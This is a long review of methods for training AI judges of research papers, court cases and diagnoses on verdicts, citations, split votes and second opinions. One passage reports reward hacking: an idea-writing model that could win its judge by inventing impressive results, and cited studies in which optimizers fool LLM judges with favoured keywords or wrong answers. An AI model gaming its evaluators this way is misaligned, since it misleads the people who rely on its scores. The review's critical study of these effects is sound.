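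In Li's study, the model saw no names, yet it gave papers by authors with some connections an average of 3.1 to 3.2 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.9 for papers by authors with none. Li interprets this to mean that connected authors write papers that score higher. But the model had trained on journal placements, so it might also have learned to reward the topics and style of connected authors, and hiding names can't distinguish between these explanations.

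Hiding authors' identities during the original review is more promising. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who studied ICLR, a conference that uses double-blind review. They examined 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint posted online could reveal the authors, but only 0.2 points when there was no preprint.

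This pattern suggests that masking works when identities stay hidden. But authors choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in other ways. The overall gap was also too small to distinguish from chance in a stricter test that repeatedly shuffled the prestige labels. The 2.8-point gap in 2026 did pass that test, but authors' identities leaked that year, so it is poor evidence of how masking normally works.

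The gap also doesn't prove that area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If they had, the papers they accepted from those authors should have turned out better than other papers with the same scores. Ibrahim and colleagues found that these papers received fewer citations. But prestige itself attracts citations, so this result doesn't rule out a higher standard. The area chairs may have used an author's institution to guess at quality, which double-blind review is meant to prevent even when the guess is accurate.

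In the comparison that Information Matters describes, reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see the authors' names. That extra disagreement might be acceptable when training a model, since averaging can reduce random disagreement but not a shared reaction to a famous name. A developer who chose the records with the highest agreement between reviewers could therefore end up with the more biased set.

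Developers also have to mask the model's input when they use it. In principle this is easier than with human reviewers, since software can delete every name and affiliation. But Howell and colleagues found that after they removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini could still correctly name who wrote six of them. The model had no internet access, and the journal published the papers after the model's training ended, but the training data had included earlier versions or news coverage. The researchers changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors. Larger models may have memorised more, so developers should repeat this check for each model they use. A model that can't name the authors may still recognise work from a prestigious group.

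Howell and colleagues consider masking more reliable than the simpler remedy of telling the model to be fair. They didn't test that remedy, but they cite research in which such instructions produced only superficial or unstable reductions in bias.

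## Training on later citations instead of verdicts

A developer who distrusts gatekeepers can train a model on what happened to the work afterwards. For research, the usual measure is how many later papers cite it. Tong and colleagues regard citations as a community's verdict, and refer to the philosopher David Hume's view that good judges could together set a standard of taste. *ReviewGuard* makes the more practical argument that a model trained on reviews inherits the reviewers' errors, while citations are a measurable sign of what other researchers went on to use.

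### Rewarding ratings that match citations

ReviewGuard started as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Its developers collected 19,317 AI papers submitted to conferences between 2018 and 2025. They first fine-tuned the model on 16,861 of them, along with their reviews, the authors' replies and the mean ratings. They call the result the Expert model, and it writes a review and gives a rating from 1 to 10.

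The second stage is reinforcement learning on the 5,567 accepted papers. The model reads the title, the abstract and the opening of the text, then writes four reviews. Each review earns a reward that depends on its rating $r$ and on the paper's citation count $c$ in December 2025:

$$\hat{c} = \min\left(10, \frac{c}{5}\right)$$

$$R = 10 - 1.8\,|r - \hat{c}| + 4B$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the rating the model should have given, and $B$ is 1 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rated it at least 7. Otherwise $B$ is 0. A paper with 40 citations has a target of 8, and any paper with 50 or more has a target of 10. If the model gives a 7 to a paper with 40 citations and to one with 200, the rewards are

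$$10 - 1.8 \times |7 - 8| = 8.2$$

$$10 - 1.8 \times |7 - 10| + 4 = 8.6$$

| Model's rating | Reward with 40 citations | Reward with 200 citations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 14.0 |

Training makes a review more likely if its reward was higher than the average of the four. A separate penalty discourages large departures from the Expert model.

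The formula doesn't account for a paper's age or field. A paper from 2018 has had seven years to collect 50 citations, while one from 2025 has had a year at most.

### Results on rejected papers

ReviewGuard's developers found that 2,365 of 10,253 papers rejected by a conference had later appeared elsewhere. They kept these papers out of both training stages and tested the model on them. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the papers' citations was 0.612, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the 1,000 most cited of these, it was 0.776, compared with 0.681 for the Expert model and 0.492 for the human reviewers.

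Two thirds of the reported advantage over the reviewers therefore came from imitating reviews, before the model was trained on any citation counts. That would be another case in which a model that imitates experts outperforms them.

The higher figure is a poor guide to how useful the model would be, because the developers chose those 1,000 papers by their future citations, which an editor wouldn't know. The developers attribute the lower correlation in the full group to noise among papers with few citations. That is plausible, but an editor would have to rank those papers too.

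The reported correlation of 0.492 for human reviewers is also hard to believe. The developers divided the 1,000 papers into ten bands by citations. The reviewers' average rating was 5.32 in the most cited band and 5.06 in the least cited, with no steady trend in between. If the mean ratings of individual papers vary by about a point, averages this flat imply a correlation of only about 0.05. ReviewGuard's averages fall clearly, from 6.48 to 5.37, so its real advantage over the reviewers may be larger than reported. But the model's own results are also inconsistent. Its correlation on a random fifth of the 2,365 papers was 0.79, much too far from 0.612 for chance to explain. Until someone reproduces the results, the exact figures deserve little weight.

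The model was also less successful at finding overlooked papers than its correlations suggest. Of the 2,365 papers, 211 had at least 29 citations. ReviewGuard rated 20 of these 7 or higher, while the reviewers had rated three that high. In a smaller test, the developers used ReviewGuard to rank 91 other rejected papers, 20 of which had at least 29 citations. Its top nine included three of those 20, while a random nine would have included two on average.

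The model also doesn't seem to depend much on a paper's methods or results. When it was given only the title and abstract, its correlation on the top 1,000 fell from 0.776 to 0.741. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model without this training, scored 0.748 from titles and abstracts. But DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, so its training data may have included information about which of the older papers had become famous.

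### Choosing the more cited of two papers

Tong and colleagues partly control for age and field by comparing papers in pairs. They started with 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and matched papers from the same subcategory and a similar date. They kept a pair if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. A pair with 24 and 16 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't. This produced 720,341 training pairs, 83 percent of them in physics.

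The model, Scientific Judge, receives the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers. It writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps. The winner had at least twice as many citations and led by at least 32. Tong and colleagues showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent. The most accurate version of Scientific Judge improved from 69.7 percent before training to 82.7 percent after. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model with no such training, scored 81.6 percent. A difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 is too small to show that the trained model is better, but it is impressive that an open model with 30 billion parameters scored about as well.

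Some of the older papers are famous enough for a model to have memorized their citation counts. In one example, Scientific Judge justified its choice of a software library with a memorized count of over 10,000 citations. Memorization can't explain all of the improvement, though, because accuracy also rose from 69.6 to 81.4 percent on 194 pairs of papers published after the base model's release.

Scientific Judge also became better at predicting peer review scores, which it hadn't trained on. On 611 pairs of ICLR papers, it picked the one with the higher mean score 88.5 percent of the time, up from 76.8 percent. The pairs were easy because Tong and colleagues had removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident, then kept only the top and bottom tenth by score. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair consisted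 of a theoretical paper on neural networks, rated 10, and a paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic, rated 0.

The result weakens the contrast between verdicts and outcomes. If training on citations helps a model predict reviewers' scores, the two labels must have much in common, at least for the best and worst papers. The choice between them matters most for middling papers and highly cited papers that reviewers disliked, but this test contains few of either.

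### Writing ideas for the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge as the reward model for Scientific Thinker, which proposes research. Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up work, each in the form of a new title and abstract. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, which takes 28 comparisons, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

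$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins}_i}{7}$$

An idea that beats five of the others earns 0.71. The researchers trained the model on 4,000 papers, then compared its ideas with those of its untrained version. For each of 200 papers, three leading language models voted on which idea would have more impact, and the trained model's idea won 81.5 percent of the time.

Most of that improvement didn't depend on citation data. When an untrained model served as the judge during training, Scientific Thinker still won 73.0 percent of its comparisons. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, and 12.5 points in a second test with later papers.

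It is much less clear that the ideas are better research. The three voting models received the same instructions as the reward model, which were to predict which paper would have more citations. Because they are different models, they might reject an idea that merely exploits a quirk of the small judge, but they are less likely to reject one that exploits a weakness all language models share. They also compared abstracts that describe experiments nobody has run. One winning abstract reports that its method found more correct answers in mathematics and programming, so a model could learn to win by inventing more impressive results. One voting model's output described that winner as "better-branded". Removing the invented results from both abstracts before the vote would be an easy way to test whether they affect the outcome.

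Tong and colleagues support their method by showing that the three-model vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4 percent of the time. But skill at judging real papers may not carry over to machine-written ideas. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested whether language models could tell more novel ideas from less novel ones. Their accuracy dropped, sometimes below chance, when other language models had written the less novel ideas. *HindSight* (2026) examined 200 machine-generated ideas and found that those a language model rated as more novel were less likely to resemble papers that researchers later published (a correlation of −0.29). Resemblance to later papers undervalues good ideas that nobody pursued, but it doesn't depend on the model's ratings.

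Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has carried out Scientific Thinker's ideas. The closest available evidence comes from hypotheses that a computer can check. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) asked language models for claims about how a neural network's settings interact, for example that one change helps more when another component is present. Other researchers had already tabulated the performance of every combination, so each claim could be judged true or false from their results.

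Yang and Shi then had an optimizer rewrite the procedure for generating claims to raise the novelty and quality ratings given by a language model judge. The ratings rose for all three generating models on both datasets, but the share of true claims fell by 46 to 68 percent. The optimized instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true.

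This was one run of the optimizer, and it changed only the procedure, not the models. Its judge had no training on outcomes, so Scientific Judge might be harder to fool. But the same thing happens when training changes the model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning against untrained judges of school mathematics easily produces wrong solutions that the judge accepts. The exploit can be as crude as putting keywords that the judge scored highly in front of every answer, which is how an optimizer raised its scores in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026).

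Until someone tests a sample of Scientific Thinker's ideas, the evidence supports only the claim that language models expect them to be cited more.

### Fashion, prestige and large fields

The main objection to citations is that they depend on more than merit. A paper on a fashionable topic or from a famous laboratory has more potential readers, and a paper in a large field can be cited by more papers. Gong and colleagues prefer journal tiers partly for this reason.

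Scientific Judge's written reasoning shows how a model can use such cues. It correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would be cited more than a paper on extracting information from text, giving Google's "brand power" as one reason. In another pair, it correctly chose a report on a new language model over a formally verified method that its reasoning described as too specialised. Tong and colleagues praise the model for avoiding "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". These are sensible ways to predict citations, but an editor who rejected a paper for such reasons would be judging badly. Training also made the model better at predicting which papers attract attention in the news and on social media, from 78.1 to 86.3 percent, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise publicity.

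Both teams reply that they have reduced the problem. Matching papers by subcategory and date prevents a paper from winning merely because its field is large. Tong and colleagues also built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points. An author's fame and a broad topic therefore can't account for the whole gain, although the papers in a pair could differ in their other authors or how fashionable their approach was.

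*ReviewGuard* reports a similar check. When its developers replaced raw citations with a paper's rank among papers from the same area and year, the correlation on the top 1,000 fell only from 0.776 to 0.729. They also retrained the model with a reward adjusted for field and year, which raised its correlation with the adjusted ranks on all 2,365 papers from 0.623 to 0.641. The adjustment therefore has little downside and seems worth making.

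The developers' simplest comparison was a basic statistical model that used the year, the conference, the authors' earlier citations and a numerical summary of the title and abstract. It reached 0.53, slightly more than the figure reported for the reviewers. The authors' records alone reached 0.42. ReviewGuard doesn't receive names, and removing those left in the text barely changed its results, but it can still pick up signs of prestige from the topic and the writing. Its developers concede that their checks "reduce but do not remove" these influences.

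Hume's argument doesn't settle the matter either, because the judges aren't independent. Researchers often find the papers they cite through other people's citations, so a thousand citations represent far fewer than a thousand separate judgments. If a whole field overlooks a paper, its citation count will reflect the same error.

One alternative is to ask experts again after publication. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a website where biomedical researchers recommend articles they consider important. After fine-tuning, the best model was right more than 80 percent of the time at separating articles with at least three recommendations from articles with none in the same journal issues. It was right less than half the time at rating articles as good, very good or exceptional, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Such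 recommendations don't depend on the size of a field, but experts can recommend only articles they have noticed.

### How acceptance affects citations

Citations also depend partly on the verdict they are supposed to correct. Acceptance at a leading conference brings a paper readers and prestige, and both bring citations. If reviewers wrongly reject a paper, the rejection can lower its citation count and make the reviewers look right.

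ReviewGuard's citation training avoids the simplest form of this problem because it used only accepted papers, so the model couldn't learn that acceptance raises citations. However, the test papers were later published in venues of very different standing, and the model's ratings correlated with that standing at 0.603. This may be because better papers reached better venues, or because better venues brought their papers more citations. Comparing papers just above and just below an acceptance threshold could help separate these effects, but neither team did this.

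A rejected paper may also have changed before it was cited. ReviewGuard reads the rejected manuscript, but the citations are to the published version, which may contain new experiments added in response to the reviews. A high citation count therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers made a mistake. The other 7,888 rejected papers have no matched publication and are missing from the main test. This is a form of the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is visible only for cases that a decision-maker approved.

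Using the model could make its training data worse. If editors pay less attention to papers with low predicted impact, fewer people will read and cite them, so the predictions will seem accurate. The ReviewGuard paper warns of this loop and recommends against using the score to accept, reject or deprioritise submissions. It proposes that editors see the score beside the human ratings and consider another review when the model's score is much higher.

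## Court dissents and the case for keeping disagreement

Verdicts and citation counts both give each training example a single right answer. Xu and colleagues think this discards useful information when judges split. A split means that qualified people read the same file and reached different conclusions, which suggests that the law or the facts left room for both.

### The loss for a 4–3 vote

Suppose four of seven judges find that a state violated someone's rights and three find that it didn't. With a majority label, the right answer is simply "violation", and a model that gives this answer a probability of $p$ has a loss of $-\log p$. A soft label divides the target in proportion to the votes:

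$$L = -\tfrac{4}{7}\log p - \tfrac{3}{7}\log(1-p)$$

| Model's probability of a violation | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.57 (4/7) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

With the majority label from a 4–3 decision, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, as it would for a 7–0 vote. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives the majority's outcome a probability of 4/7, and much higher when the model is 99 percent sure of that outcome.

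Training on the majority label teaches a model to predict which side wins, while training on the soft label teaches it to predict how a randomly chosen member of the panel would vote. Suppose a model learned the votes perfectly and saw only cases that ended 6–1. It would give the winning side a probability of 86 percent, but that side would win every time, so the model would look underconfident on a standard calibration test. A lawyer estimating the chance of winning needs the probability of the outcome, but the probability of a single member's vote is more useful to someone deciding which cases need a closer look.

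### Split votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Xu and colleagues took the judges' votes from the court's public database, where judgments record results such as no violation "by nine votes to eight". Routine cases go to a committee of three judges, others to a Chamber of seven, and a few to a Grand Chamber of 17. The dataset covers about 11,000 cases and 17,604 allegations that a state had violated a particular article of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges split on about 7 percent of the allegations. In about 60 percent of the split Chamber votes, only one judge dissented.

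The researchers list several possible sources of disagreement. A rule may allow more than one reading, the file may be long and confusing, or the case may raise a contested social question. Judges also come from 46 countries and differ in their legal training and values. The researchers think carelessness probably matters little because nobody has documented it at this court.

They tested some of these explanations by measuring how evenly the judges split. Their measure, entropy with natural logarithms, is 0.41 for a 6–1 vote and 0.68 for a 4–3 vote.

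| Feature of the case | Mean entropy without it | Mean entropy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Heard by the Grand Chamber | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Brought against a strong democracy | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Vulnerable applicant | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Later named a "key case" by the court | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that social and political context divides the judges more than uncertainty about the rules does. Their evidence is weak. The difference for strong democracies is statistically clear but tiny. The difference for vulnerable applicants is larger, but its t-value of −1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the reported 0.006. The researchers use key cases to represent unclear law, but the court chooses these cases after deciding them and may prefer ones on which its judges agreed. The averages are also so close to 0.5 that the comparison must cover only split votes, so it can't explain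 why some cases divide the judges and most don't.

The researchers then trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, to predict violations from the facts and the allegations. They trained one version on majority labels and another on soft labels. For a third, they applied temperature scaling to the first version, which makes all its probabilities less extreme without changing its answers. The table shows the results for 1,463 unanimous and 112 split allegations. F1 measures accuracy on a scale up to 100 and penalises both missed violations and false alarms. The distance is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's probability and the judges' votes.

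| Training | F1, unanimous | F1, split | Distance, unanimous | Distance, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 69.3 | 53.7 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Soft labels | 67.3 | 46.2 | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| Majority labels, then temperature scaling | 69.3 | 53.7 | 37.2 | 28.3 |

The models did worse on cases that split the judges. But among those cases, the model's difficulty with a case was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges divided (a correlation of −0.07). Training on soft labels barely brought the model's predictions closer to the votes. One likely reason is that soft labels changed only 960 of the 14,513 training labels, many of them just from 100 to 86 percent.

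Temperature scaling seems to help with split cases, but it does so by pushing every probability towards 50 percent, which makes predictions for unanimous cases worse. If 60 percent of the split votes were 6–1 and the rest 5–2 or 4–3, a program that always answered 50 percent would miss the split votes by 24 to 30 points on average. None of the three versions clearly beat that. The result is stronger evidence against this small model and this amount of data than against soft labels in general.

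### Whether newer models recognise a close case

Models can also be confidently wrong where experts disagree. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, asked legal experts whether 1,015 passages from French judgments applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. Two experts disagreed about 339 passages (kappa = 0.33), and a third settled those. Among passages finally judged not to apply the article, the best combination of models misclassified 14.3 percent of the disputed ones and 8.4 percent of the others. Its calibration error was twice as large on disputed passages as on the others.

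Floro and colleagues emphasise that two thirds of these false positives came from the disputed third of the passages. However, the third expert usually said no, so disputed passages made up 56 percent of all the negatives and would produce about that share of the false positives even if errors were spread evenly. One of the first two experts also said yes to 67 percent of passages and the other to 50 percent, so some of their disagreement came from how strict each was rather than from ambiguity in the passages.

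In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 U.S. federal appeals decided by 2–1 votes. They had a language model reduce each to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names to make the cases harder to recognise. To measure uncertainty, they asked three leading 2024 models each question 20 times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make answers repeatable. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 11 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50 percent. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis; the answers gave different weight to the same arguments, much as the judges had.

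This doesn't show that the models detected close cases. The questions that drew inconsistent answers mostly differed from model to model, and the study included no unanimous appeals for comparison. The models' answers matched the court's decisions between 46 and 54 percent of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report a margin of error of one percentage point, but this treats 20 answers to the same question as independent. With only 500 questions, the margin is closer to four points, so all three models' results are compatible with guessing.

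More recent models give some reason for optimism, since their uncertainty tracked expert disagreement in one study. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 489 U.S. Supreme Court cases that each had one majority opinion and one dissent. For 110 of them, three legally trained annotators answered 14 questions about the philosophy behind each opinion, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. Ten current models answered the same questions. All of them chose "unknown" more often when the annotators split 2–1 than when they agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. The study measured disagreement among annotators rather than judges' votes.

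### Models of individual judges

A soft label records how many judges took each side but not which ones, so it loses information if particular judges differ in consistent ways. According to *DRAssist* (2025), Guimerà and Sales-Pardo correctly predicted 83 percent of Supreme Court justices' votes from the other eight votes and the justices' past voting, without using the content of the case. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because the other eight votes usually show which side has the majority, and most justices vote with it.

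Other researchers model each judge's decisions directly. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found that small formulas could generally capture how judges in Harris County, Texas, set bail for minor offences. They suggest paying more attention to the decisions that the formulas don't explain. Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026), in *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, trained a model that represents each judge with 48 learned numbers. The model relied more on the judge's identity for outcomes that turned on complex facts, where one would expect judges to have the most discretion, than for routine ones such as default judgments.

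Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, compared models of individual judges with a general model that did not take the judge's identity into account. The cases were French appeals over where children should live after their parents separate, a question for which the law sets few firm criteria. A language model extracted facts such as each parent's request, housing and history of abuse from 10,306 cases. Zambrano then trained a separate model for each of 13 presiding judges, giving the judges invented names because French law restricts the profiling of judges. There were between 308 and 824 rulings for each judge, and 11,975 rulings by other judges for the general model.

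Zambrano highlights a score of 92.9 for the best judge-specific model against 82.6 for the general one. These scores come from different cases and different statistical methods, and the higher one rests on only 63 rulings. It is fairer to compare how the two kinds of model did on the same judge's cases:

| Method | Judges predicted better by their own model | Average advantage, in F1 points |
|---|---|---|
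| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 9 of 13 | 2.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | 5.8 |

The judge-specific models did better on average despite having far less data. But the advantage may not come entirely from learning how each judge decides. Each ruling concerns one child, and siblings often get the same ruling. The test sets are a fifth of each judge's rulings, rounded up, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by child and not by family. A judge's own model could then have trained on one child's ruling and been tested on a sibling's, while the general model never saw that family. The models may also have learned local practice, since most judges worked in only one city. A Bordeaux judge's random forest predicted one Chambéry judge's rulings better (89) than that judge's own did (81), though on only 82 rulings.

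Zheng and colleagues tried describing a judge's philosophy instead. A model read a justice's earlier opinions and summarised them on the 14 scales. It then predicted the justice's answer to the main legal question in a new case without seeing the justice's name. Every case appeared twice, once for the justice who wrote the majority opinion and once for the one who wrote the dissent.

Without the profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91 percent of the time, probably because they remembered these well-known decisions. Adding the profile raised their accuracy on dissenters from 9 to 41 percent and lowered it on majority authors from 91 to 83 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 50 to 62 percent, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71 percent. The gain doesn't depend only on politics, because most of it remained when the researchers removed the scale closest to political ideology.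 The models still put most dissenters on the wrong side, so a developer who wants a model to represent a minority view can't assume that a description of the judge will be enough.

### Choosing the jury

If a model can predict each person's answer, somebody has to decide how to combine the answers. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives this decision to the user. Its system first learns to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new item. The user then allocates the seats on a jury, for example to people with particular backgrounds. The system repeatedly draws a jury of people who fit those seats and averages their predicted answers. It reports the median of these averages.

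The jury's makeup can decide the result. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6, and that theorists would give a certain paper a 4 and experimentalists an 8. A jury of eight theorists and four experimentalists gives it 5.3, and a jury with the opposite balance gives it 6.7. Ordinary labels also depend on the mix of reviewers, but that mix depends on who happened to review the paper. Jury learning makes the choice visible, but it doesn't determine which jury is right, and a user could pick the jury that gives the answer they want.

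It also needs several labels from each person and a way to tell whose they are. Courts that publish signed opinions can provide both, but ICLR's public records can't, because its reviewers are anonymous.

### A researcher's taste from 15 comparisons

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, collected new judgments from named individuals instead. Seven specialists in quantum algorithms each chose between 15 pairs of research proposals for training and ten more for testing. The system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth. It predicts that a researcher will prefer proposal A to proposal B if

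$$U = \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

where $x_k$ is A's lead on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is how much the researcher cares about it. Suppose A is 2 points more novel and 1 point less general. Someone who gives both criteria a weight of 1 prefers A, since $U = 1$. Someone who gives generality a weight of 3 prefers B, since $U = -1$. The system also learns rules that apply only in particular circumstances.

Fifteen choices are too few to learn all this from scratch, so the system starts with weights and rules meant to represent the whole field, then adjusts them to fit each researcher. The starting weights and rules are based on preferences from a panel of language models, which used evidence that emerged after the proposals, such as later papers.

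The method scored 0.693 on a measure that requires the same correct choice in both orders and gives more weight to choices the researchers felt sure about. The best competing method scored 0.642, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 when given the 15 choices in a prompt. But the starting point, with no information about the individual, scored 0.680, so the improvement from personalisation is worth about one of the 70 test pairs. Personalisation helped a smaller model more, raising its score from 0.538 to 0.613.

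The researchers' tastes differed, and two of them made opposite choices about the same pairs. In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields engaged more with the personalised system's suggestion in 68 percent of direct comparisons, excluding ties. The other system was a model with the researcher's history in its prompt, so the trial doesn't show how much the personal adjustment added beyond the general one.

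### What a dissent can teach

A dissent also contains reasons, which a vote count leaves out. It is often the best available case for the losing side, written by a judge who knew the majority's arguments. A developer could use pairs of majority opinions and dissents to train a model to argue both sides of a question or to find the weak points in a decision. There is plenty of material, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme estimate that about 13,000 appeals since 1950 meet the criteria for their dataset.

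Some dissents later become law. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that states didn't have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant facing a serious criminal charge. Justice Hugo Black dissented. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the Court unanimously overruled *Betts*, and Black wrote the opinion. A majority label from 1942 would have given Black's view no weight, while a soft label would have given it a weight of one third.

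But dissents often have no later effect, as Xu and colleagues note, and the 1942 vote didn't show that this one would be different. To learn which dissents anticipate a change in the law, a model would also need the later decisions. That would be a form of training on outcomes, and in this example the outcome took 21 years to arrive.

### Why a vote count can mislead

The majority opinion in a 2–1 appeal is as binding as a unanimous one. A model would be giving bad advice if it told a client with an identical case in the same circuit that the losing argument had a one-in-three chance because one of three judges accepted it. The split matters when the new case differs from the old one or when a higher court might reconsider the rule. A legal model therefore needs to learn the decision as the current rule and the vote as a separate sign of how contested it was.

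Judges don't always vote the way they think, either. Dissent aversion hides some disagreement in the U.S. courts of appeals, and other motives can lead judges to dissent. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that judges at the European Court of Human Rights dissent more often when the court finds a violation by their own country. In a soft label, such a vote counts as evidence that the case was close. Since most split Chamber votes have a single dissenter, this could affect many labels, and there is no way to tell which ones from vote totals alone.

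Some courts publish no dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its deliberations secret, so a soft label would record every decision as unanimous. A developer who pooled its records with those of the European Court of Human Rights could teach a model that EU law is more settled than human rights law, when the real difference is that only the human rights court publishes its votes. French courts also keep their votes secret, so Zambrano's models of individual judges describe the panels those judges led.

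## Clinical second opinions

Two doctors who advise the same patient usually don't have the same information, unlike the judges on a panel, who read the same file at the same time. The second doctor sees the patient later, often with new test results, and usually knows what the first doctor concluded. A changed diagnosis in a hospital's files may therefore reflect new information rather than a difference in judgment.

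### Which patients get a second opinion

*Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli et al., 2021) describes several ways a second opinion can start. A patient asks for one, a doctor wants a colleague's advice, an insurer requires one to avoid paying for unnecessary treatment, or a hospital routinely has a second specialist read scans and biopsies. All but the routine readings favour difficult, expensive or disputed cases. Doctors add to this skew because they are less likely to tell old and poorly educated patients that they can seek a second opinion (Benbassat, 2019, *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities*).

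*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) examined patients whom primary care clinicians referred to the Mayo Clinic in 2009 and 2010. Mayo gave 21 percent of them a completely different diagnosis, refined the referral diagnosis for 66 percent, and confirmed it for 12 percent. Patients whose diagnosis changed completely cost significantly more to treat in the first 30 days.

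Mayo Clinic said in a news item that more than one in five patients may have been misdiagnosed. The study is weak evidence for this because it checked the referring clinicians' diagnoses only against Mayo's own. Some clinicians referring patients with puzzling illnesses may also have recorded a diagnosis as a first guess. The figure can't be applied to patients whose clinicians felt no need to refer them.

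A count of new diagnoses can be a misleading measure of disagreement between doctors. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, followed 173 patients who came to a Utrecht hospital for a second opinion, and 23 of them (13 percent) received a new diagnosis. But 147 of the patients had arrived without any diagnosis, and only two of the 23 new diagnoses replaced an earlier one. A model trained to predict new diagnoses from these files would mostly learn which unexplained symptoms a second doctor can explain, and little about where doctors disagree.

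Burger and colleagues counted a diagnosis as definitive when the treating doctor considered it established. Two experienced internists checked the diagnoses, but they worked from the same case records. Outcomes give some support to the new diagnoses, since symptoms improved or disappeared in 52 percent of patients who received one and 25 percent of those who didn't. However, patients with an identifiable illness may be easier to treat, and the files don't show what happened to a quarter of the patients who started a new treatment.

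Patients also tend to prefer the second opinion, but their preference can't establish which doctor was right. In *Seeking a second medical opinion*, an Israeli survey, 91 percent of the 177 people who answered the question preferred the second opinion to the first.

### Knowing the first diagnosis

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports a randomised trial of whether the first diagnosis influences the second doctor. Each specialist examined a set of 18 biopsies of moles and possible melanomas under the microscope in two phases. According to HealthDay (2022), 149 specialists made 5,322 interpretations.

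Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports that dermatopathologists gave more severe diagnoses when they knew an earlier doctor had given a more severe one, and milder diagnoses when the earlier one was milder. Even specialists who said that earlier diagnoses didn't influence them did this. Some switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. The researchers recommend hiding the first opinion from anyone who is supposed to give an independent one.

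Two matching diagnoses in a patient's file are weaker evidence than two independent ones, because the second doctor may have known the first opinion. That knowledge makes doctors look more united than they are, while the selection of hard cases for second opinions makes them look more divided than they would be about ordinary patients. Estimating the true rate of disagreement from the files requires knowing the size of both effects.

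### Predicting disagreement directly

Raghu and colleagues largely avoided these problems by using photographs that several doctors had graded individually. The photographs show the back of the eye, where diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, a form of damage that may lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form), and a patient graded 3 or higher needs to see a specialist. Most photographs had between one and three grades. Doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist on more than 20 percent of them.

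Raghu and colleagues wanted a model that could identify the patients about whom doctors would disagree, so that a hospital could get second opinions for them. One way is to train a diagnostic model to predict the share of doctors who would give each grade, then use its predictions to calculate $U$, the chance that two grades would differ. The researchers instead proposed calculating $U$ from the doctors' actual grades and training a model to predict it directly.

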